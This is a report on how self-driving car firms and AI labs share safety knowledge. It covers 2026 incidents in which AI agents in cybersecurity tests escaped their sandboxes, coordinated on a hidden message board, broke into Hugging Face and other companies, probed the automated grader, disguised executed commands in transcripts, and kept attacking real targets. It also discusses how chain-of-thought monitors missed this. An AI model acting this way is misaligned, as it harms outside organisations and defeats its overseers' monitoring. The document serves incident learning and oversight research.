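Sandhaus and colleagues identify two barriers to sharing data that are deeper than privacy or cost. Participants did not consider privacy the main obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred faces. They also did not blame the cost of storing and sending huge files, which existing tools could reduce.

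First, crash data can reveal how a company builds its cars. Participants named four things a competitor might learn from it: how the company defines a dangerous event, how its machine-learning systems work, where its cars fail, and who might be legally responsible. One engineer said that a person lying on the ground had become his team's key sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor that saw how the team had labeled its data could learn to search for the same sign.

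The second barrier is that participants saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, even though they accepted that road safety was a public good. One called data "the new gold", and another described an in-house team of 600 to 700 people who labeled data. A company that has paid for such work may not want to share the results with a competitor that has not. Similarly, each firm in Gordon and colleagues' model prefers to benefit from the other's spending.

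The same record can be both a safety lesson and a competitive asset. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in every 10 million miles. A company that drives 5 million miles a month will encounter it after two months on average, while a competitor that drives 1 million will take ten. If they share records, both will learn of it after about 50 days. The larger company will learn of it ten days sooner but lose its eight-month lead. Without sharing, the smaller company's cars will spend those eight months on public roads unprepared for the situation.

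Removing the company's name would not solve this problem, because a self-driving company's data describes the product it is trying to sell. One participant warned that competitors could work out the design of a car's sensors from it. Airlines, by contrast, can pool flight data partly because many of them fly the same models of plane, so the data reveals little that is unique to one airline.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose several ways around these barriers:

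- Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them.
- Universities could act as intermediaries, receiving limited data for particular safety purposes and publishing enough for others to check the results.
- Governments could require companies to share essential safety knowledge while letting them protect competitive designs, and could help pay for preparing the data.

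The simulator would protect a company's software, but not its knowledge of which situations are dangerous. Several participants said that identifying a dangerous situation could take more work than solving it, so even a bare description of the road would help a competitor. Universities may be an easier starting point. Several participants said they would be more willing to share with academics, because it would improve their company's reputation and expose less to competitors.

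Some participants also suggested training a shared model on each company's data without moving the data. One participant estimated that this approach had improved healthcare algorithms by 30% to 40%. A shared model might make every company's cars better at recognizing hazards, but it would not show regulators or the public why a particular car crashed.

The study is small and relied on the researchers' personal contacts, so it may overrepresent people who are willing to talk. It reflects a Western viewpoint, and most participants were engineers and researchers rather than the executives and lawyers who usually decide what to release. But the participants' account of competition fits what Waymo told the court and how Tesla justified its redactions.

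A government that adopted the third proposal would have to decide which knowledge is essential to safety and which is competitive design, and this would be difficult. In its lawsuit, for example, Waymo treated its methods for analyzing collisions as trade secrets, but a competitor might need that information to prevent a similar crash.

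## AI labs from 2023 to mid-2026: promises to share and criticism of rivals

Regulators had to order self-driving car companies to report their crashes, whereas the leading AI labs promised in 2023 to share safety information voluntarily. By early 2026 the labs were exchanging some of it through a private channel. During the same period, researchers at two of the labs publicly criticized a competitor's safety record, and those two labs also tested each other's models.

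### The promises of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the second as a commitment to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

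The 2023 White House commitments required little information sharing in practice. Each company had to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks, but companies did not have to report any particular kind of event to it or meet a deadline for reporting. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

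Five days after the first companies signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body for work on AI safety. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), said the body would build "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and others. Members had to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint projects. The announcement did not mention inspections, grades or penalties like those INPO used with nuclear operators. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

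Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, four of which concerned information sharing, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. All 16 companies had joined a forum, because all belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Nine had shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

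The Forum's six members also had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum changed their behavior, because companies that were already more open may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to the Forum. Because they counted only public evidence, a company that privately warned its competitors could have scored zero.

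### The Forum's 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to produce an agreement on *information sharing*, the ongoing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. On March 28, 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to arrange legal protections.

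| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), other deceptive inputs, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
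| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

The agreement is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, including those weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is voluntary, and at first only members could receive the information.

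It is less clear whether the agreement covers a model's own misconduct during testing. Suppose a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. Its hacking skill and ability to act on its own would fit under capabilities of concern. The hole in the test environment might count as an exploitable flaw, although the Forum's examples of flaws all involve people attacking or tricking a model. The threats category fits badly because it covers cases where the model is the target.

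A lab could therefore probably share much of what it learned from such an incident. But no category plainly covers the event itself, including what the model did, how long staff took to notice and whom it harmed. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers more.

The agreement also limits how a competitor can use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's policy brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Marketing is not one of them, so a member that used a shared failure to win customers would apparently break the agreement. This partly addresses the risk in Gal-Or and Ghose's model that shared information will drive customers to a rival. However, the brief does not explain how the Forum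 would detect or respond to a violation.

### What the labs exchanged and what outsiders could see

Even before the agreement, the Forum had helped labs alert each other to work they were publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It said the exchanges had helped members make their models safer, but it did not report how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they arrived or which flaws anyone had fixed.

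Outsiders had seen even less the year before. In a 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, wrote that details of how the agreement worked and how members used it were "unclear". It found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is not a Forum member. It also found no visible evidence that xAI systematically shared information about its models' failures with other companies.

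The labs may have had procedures they did not publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for AI safety incidents and had recently withdrawn a version of GPT-4o because an update had made it too flattering.

Some labs regularly published reports about people who misused their models. The Future of Life Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, including reports on state-linked hackers and covert influence campaigns, and Anthropic published similar ones. These reports can warn other labs about the same attackers. They also show the lab catching someone else's wrongdoing, whereas a lab that reports its own model's misconduct has to explain its own mistake.

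### Sharing, reporting and response

In its brief of May 12, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum argued that policymakers often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing goes in several directions, so that everyone can learn before the next problem. Incident reporting usually goes only from a company to an authority. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected lab leads this work, with outside help if necessary.

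The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting for most near misses and other minor incidents. If the law required a formal report for each one, authorities might receive so many that they overlooked the serious cases. The Forum also warned that companies would share less if telling other members about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it.

Aviation partly supports this argument, since NASA's reporting system collects reports of near misses partly by shielding pilots from punishment. But NASA publishes its findings for every airline, while the Forum shares information only among its members. The Forum also has an interest in narrow reporting rules, because its members would have to comply with broader ones.

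Two days later, the Forum presented the same distinctions at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In its slides, which NIST published under the same title (2026), the Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

Under this division, if a lab's model breaks into a company's network, the lab's response team works to stop the damage, and the lab may have to notify an authority. Neither step necessarily informs other labs whose models could do the same thing. They find out only if the lab chooses to tell them, the authority passes the warning on, or the news becomes public.

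### The criticism of xAI

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Soon afterward, xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report where labs usually describe a model's safety tests and limitations.

xAI apologized for the antisemitic remarks and explained some similar problems in Grok 4, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions and posted the details publicly. Other labs could use this explanation to check whether their own chatbots picked up their identity or opinions from web searches.

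Researchers at two competing labs were more concerned that xAI had released Grok 4 without safety documentation. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition".

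The criticism seems warranted. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. It had not published a system card for Grok 4, as anyone could check. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also objected to labs withholding the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

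The critics also gave rivals credit or acknowledged problems at their own companies. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Barak credited Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek with publishing safety information. Marks acknowledged problems with the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

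Rivalry may also have motivated the critics. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* reports that xAI had quickly developed models that beat OpenAI's and Google's. xAI was also trying to sell its models to the Pentagon and to businesses, so the critics' employers could benefit if those customers lost confidence in it. OpenAI and Google had their own lapses in safety reporting. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had waited months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

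Marks also claimed more than the public evidence supported. He wrote that other labs at least did something to assess safety before release and documented it, and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, disputed this, saying the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He did not give the results, so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were adequate.

The critics were right on their main point, that xAI had promised transparency and then released a powerful model without publishing its safety tests. Barak's and Marks's posts count as disparagement, but the two researchers were also trying to hold xAI to a standard it had accepted. They wanted xAI to publish its test results, which would have helped other labs as well as the public.

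Their motives are harder to determine. They posted as individuals, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to TechCrunch's request for comment. It is also unclear whether either lab checked its own chatbot for the faults xAI had found in Grok.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic took a more cooperative approach in the summer of 2025, when each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They published the results on August 27, about six weeks after the Grok criticism. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which were designed to reason through a problem before answering.

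| What OpenAI tested | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Whether a model keeps following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination, or making up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
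| Scheming, or secretly working against what developers or users want | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

Anthropic used simulated situations to test OpenAI's models for behavior such as sabotage, self-preservation and helping with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned with their developers' intentions. The o3 model was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

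OpenAI cautioned against using the results to rank the two companies. Each lab knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. One test used prompts originally written to find weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the Claude models may have looked stronger than they would have against prompts aimed at them. In one jailbreak scenario, an apparent gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes.

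Still, the tests gave each lab an outside check on its work. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results largely confirmed OpenAI's existing research priorities, but that some of Anthropic's tests explored unusual behavior that OpenAI's did not cover. OpenAI also published results in which Anthropic did better, which a company interested only in setting itself apart from rivals would have had reason to leave out.

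The labs made the exercise possible by giving each other access to models with fewer safeguards, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Some safeguards would otherwise have interfered with the tests. Each lab could embarrass the other, but both published on the same day, so neither had to expose its faults alone.

The choice of models also reduced the risk. Both labs tested models that were already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so it could describe the newer model's improvements alongside the older models' weaknesses.

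The labs continued to compete despite this cooperation. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had violated a ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Both men hoped the labs would repeat the tests, though access depended on each company's continued goodwill.

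Some labs later tried working through an outside organization. Starting in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and METR prepared private reports, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A lab could reveal sensitive details to an evaluator without giving them directly to a competitor, much as airlines send flight data to MITRE.

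### What remained untested

Labs had also disclosed some of their own embarrassing mistakes. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally let automated graders read some models' chains of thought during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and researchers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its intentions.

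OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* described these incidents as "failures worth reporting and learning from". OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the evidence and mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

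Anthropic had already disclosed the same kind of mistake. A technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in training Claude Mythos and affected two other models. An earlier error had also affected one of those models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering the earlier error. Other labs could use these disclosures to check their own training, although it is unclear whether Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to look for the problem.

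Both labs could investigate these mistakes before deciding what to publish, because no outside victim was waiting for an explanation. The Forum's public descriptions of its agreement include no deadline for warning other members. As of June 2026, no incident had required a lab to tell its competitors within days that its model had caused harm, while it was still investigating.

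## July to October 2026: after OpenAI's disclosure, other labs search their own records

In July 2026, OpenAI had to explain a break-in by its models while it was still investigating. Anthropic started searching its own records for a similar failure two days after OpenAI's disclosure and published its findings a week later. Meta and Google confirmed their own incidents only after reporters learned of them.

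### The breach and the calls for details

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in environments that should have had no internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got online, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the tests. OpenAI later reported that between July 11 and 13 the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

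Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed the incident on July 21. In its first post about the incident, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate, but the alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

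The first account did not explain how the models had worked together or why OpenAI's controls had failed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the competing startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalized its behavior. The article also reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail "so we can learn from it", and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to examine.

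Schulman asked how the agents had reasoned, which is information that engineers at any lab could use to check their own models. However, a competitor loses nothing by asking, and the answers might have embarrassed OpenAI.

OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It added some facts on July 28 and 29, presented more at a security conference on August 5, and published the full report on August 26, which was 36 days after its first disclosure.

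### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board to reach other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.

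On July 5, after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary published the same day, OpenAI changed "could" to "should".

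The late-May warning came about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, roughly the same as the time between the United crew's near miss and the crash of TWA Flight 514. United's warning had to reach a competing airline, while OpenAI's only had to reach other teams at OpenAI. OpenAI did warn one outside company in time, telling JFrog, which makes the software behind the failed service, on July 6 about a flaw the agents had exploited.

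### Anthropic's review, July 23 to 30

Nobody had told Anthropic of a problem when it began its retrospective review. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

- Thursday, July 23: Staff began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests. They found signs that Claude, Anthropic's model, may have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day.
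- Friday, July 24: They identified three incidents.
- Monday, July 27: They notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved, and tried to notify the three organizations that Claude had broken into. They could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.
- Thursday, July 30: Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which are recorded sessions of a model working on a set task. Six involved a break-in, four of them at the same organization. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

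In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into a company's application and stopped once it realized the target was real.

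Anthropic's staff took two days to find failures that had been in the company's records for months. OpenAI's disclosure gave them a reason to look. This is much clearer evidence of learning from a competitor than anything that followed Uber's crash in Tempe.

The quick discovery also raised the question of why Anthropic had not looked earlier. "It seems like they weren't even looking," said one critic quoted by CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Anthropic replied that it did monitor tests in real time but, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, had not set up the monitoring to catch this problem.

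Anthropic urged other labs to run similar reviews, and its post gave them enough detail to start. They could check whether supposedly sealed tests had internet access and whether the instructions specified which systems the model could attack. They could also check the names of fictional targets, because in one test the invented company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also named the vendor, Irregular, so Irregular's other customers knew whom to ask.

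Publishing was also in Anthropic's interest. By July 27, Irregular and at least two of the affected organizations knew what had happened, so Anthropic could not count on keeping the incidents secret.

### How Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI

Near the end of the July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report. It then wrote that its own incidents were "otherwise quite different" and gave four reasons:

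- Anthropic had found the incidents through its own proactive review, before the affected organizations noticed anything.
- Claude had used an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out.
- The incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. In other words, the main fault lay in the test setup and not in the model's goals or judgment.
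- Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it realized it was in a real environment.

All four comparisons favored Anthropic, but Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of any fault, so this is differentiation rather than disparagement. The first two comparisons were less flattering to Anthropic than they sounded. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review, so it was proactive only in that no victim had complained. And because the connection was open, Claude needed less skill to leave Anthropic's tests than OpenAI's models had needed to leave theirs.

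Anthropic left other differences out of the comparison. OpenAI had detected its agents within days of the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic had missed its earliest known incident for months. In four of the six runs, Claude recognized that its target was real and attacked anyway. Anthropic disclosed both facts elsewhere in the post.

The third distinction mattered most to other labs. If the failure was operational, a lab could fix it by checking the network and the instructions. If it was an alignment failure, the lab also had to examine the model, which might behave badly in other settings. A lab that trusted Anthropic's July description might have stopped after checking the network.

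### Anthropic changes its mind

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that description and judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that the models had acted in ways their developers did not want. It found that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued its task even when doing so might cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

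The new judgment rested partly on experiments with the recorded sessions. Researchers restarted a model partway through a session, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did next. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

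The experiments also weakened the fourth distinction. The recent model that had stopped its attack in July continued it in most of the reruns, so Anthropic may have been lucky the first time. More encouragingly, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clear limits in the instructions might help.

The July search was also incomplete. It relied on AI agents to go through the transcripts and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while preparing records for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

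Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Using one model to check another has limits. Anthropic found that a new chain-of-thought monitor would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the monitor accepted the model's written claims that nothing around it was real. The large search caught the incident, but a similar error could have hidden others from it.

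Anthropic also built new tests from these failures and from those of its competitors. One drew on parts of the Hugging Face breach. Another recreated the faulty exercise that had led to the Mythos 5 incident. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These rates may not predict behavior on the real internet, because the test was a simulation and the newer models took such actions only after stating that it was one.

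Anthropic has shown more clearly than any other lab that it used a competitor's failure to test its own models. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it.

### Meta and Google confirm their incidents

Meta was next. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, by Mann in The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident on August 5. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

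Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. The statement named the vendor but gave other labs little else to check. By contrast, Anthropic had written that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though the same vendor was involved. In a letter to Meta two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

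Google waited much longer to disclose its incidents. On September 18, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it, the company confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google had known about the intrusions since the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). According to Willison's summary of the newspaper's report, Google had decided that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company.

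| Company | When it learned | When the public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | July 19–20 | July 21 | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | July 24 | July 30 | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Late July | August 5 | A report in The Information |
| Google | Late July | September 18 | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |

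Google's choice is defensible. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that the company had contacted the affected organizations and worked with its testing partner on changes. Anthropic had already published a description of the fault, so Google could have added little about how the models got online.

Google could have added evidence about how different models behave after the same mistake. By Google's account, Gemini stopped in all three cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept going in all four of its runs. Other labs had reason to want to know why the models differed. Google's silence also delayed a comparison that would have favored its own model, much as Tesla's redactions had hidden crash reports that mostly helped Tesla's reputation.

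In the earlier worked example, staying silent was the better choice only if the chance of discovery was below 47%. Reporters discovered both Meta's incident and Google's, so a lab that relied on secrecy in the summer of 2026 was probably underestimating its risk of discovery. Two cases cannot establish the actual odds, however, because nobody can count the incidents that stayed secret.

### One testing vendor behind several incidents

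Irregular's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026) quotes Irregular as calling Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's incidents also had this cause. OpenAI had separately reported incidents in tests with Irregular.

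The apparent string of breakouts was therefore mostly one supplier's problem, as Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. It would be a mistake to count each company's announcement as new evidence that labs were losing control of their models.

Irregular's mistake does not explain everything, though. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's model found its own way online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests and the model then took unauthorized actions. Irregular's mistake also explains only how models reached real companies, not why some kept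 attacking after they recognized that the companies were real.

The shared vendor exposed several labs to the same weakness and also helped warn them about it. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before Anthropic's review. It notified Irregular on July 27, and an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic's message likely prompted those notices, in which case the warning reached its competitors within days.

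No lab had to contact a competitor directly. Irregular's role resembled that of MITRE, which combines data from rival airlines. But unlike MITRE, which does not operate flights, Irregular was not an independent investigator, because it had helped create the fault and needed the labs' business. An unnamed source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which suggests that they shared the blame.

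Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side and was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely. A good paper could help labs that use other vendors or run their own tests. The direct warnings went only to labs Irregular considered relevant, so a competitor with a similar fault in its own test environment would have had to learn from the public accounts.

### What other labs could use from OpenAI's reports

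OpenAI's technical report of August 26 was 37 pages long, and a separate report by METR and Redwood Research was 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that the lessons applied to the whole industry, and several were specific enough for another lab to act on.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. Other labs could remove broken tasks from their tests or train models to stop and report that a task seems impossible.

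OpenAI also found that it had accidentally encouraged some of the behavior by sometimes rewarding models during training after they cheated or tampered with the systems around them. This kind of probing increased during one training run. A competitor could search its own training records for the same pattern.

The most practical lessons concerned monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many models' chains of thought, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

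The METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), added evidence about the agents' motives. It examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had written in July that they were trying to obtain the test's solutions. Most could already produce the correct answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A lab that only hid its answer keys would miss an important part of the problem.

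The report also largely answered Schulman's questions. No single top-level agent ran the operation, although one sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One had held back but resumed after taking another agent's message as authorization.

Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale examples in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. A lab's findings may therefore depend on which records it searches, and a review based only on transcripts could miss commands that agents had disguised.

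### What stayed private

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI's report covers some of these topics, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

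Investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. The company invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some numbers to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from cases they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

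METR depends on good relationships with the labs and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that this concern had affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR was broader in some ways. It gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

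METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with investigators able to run the models and analyze their training data. The Hugging Face investigation fell short of that because the earlier training incidents were out of scope.

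OpenAI described what its monitoring had detected in May, June and early July, but did not fully explain why the warnings failed to reach the right people. That may be the most important gap in the disclosure for other labs. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### What outsiders found

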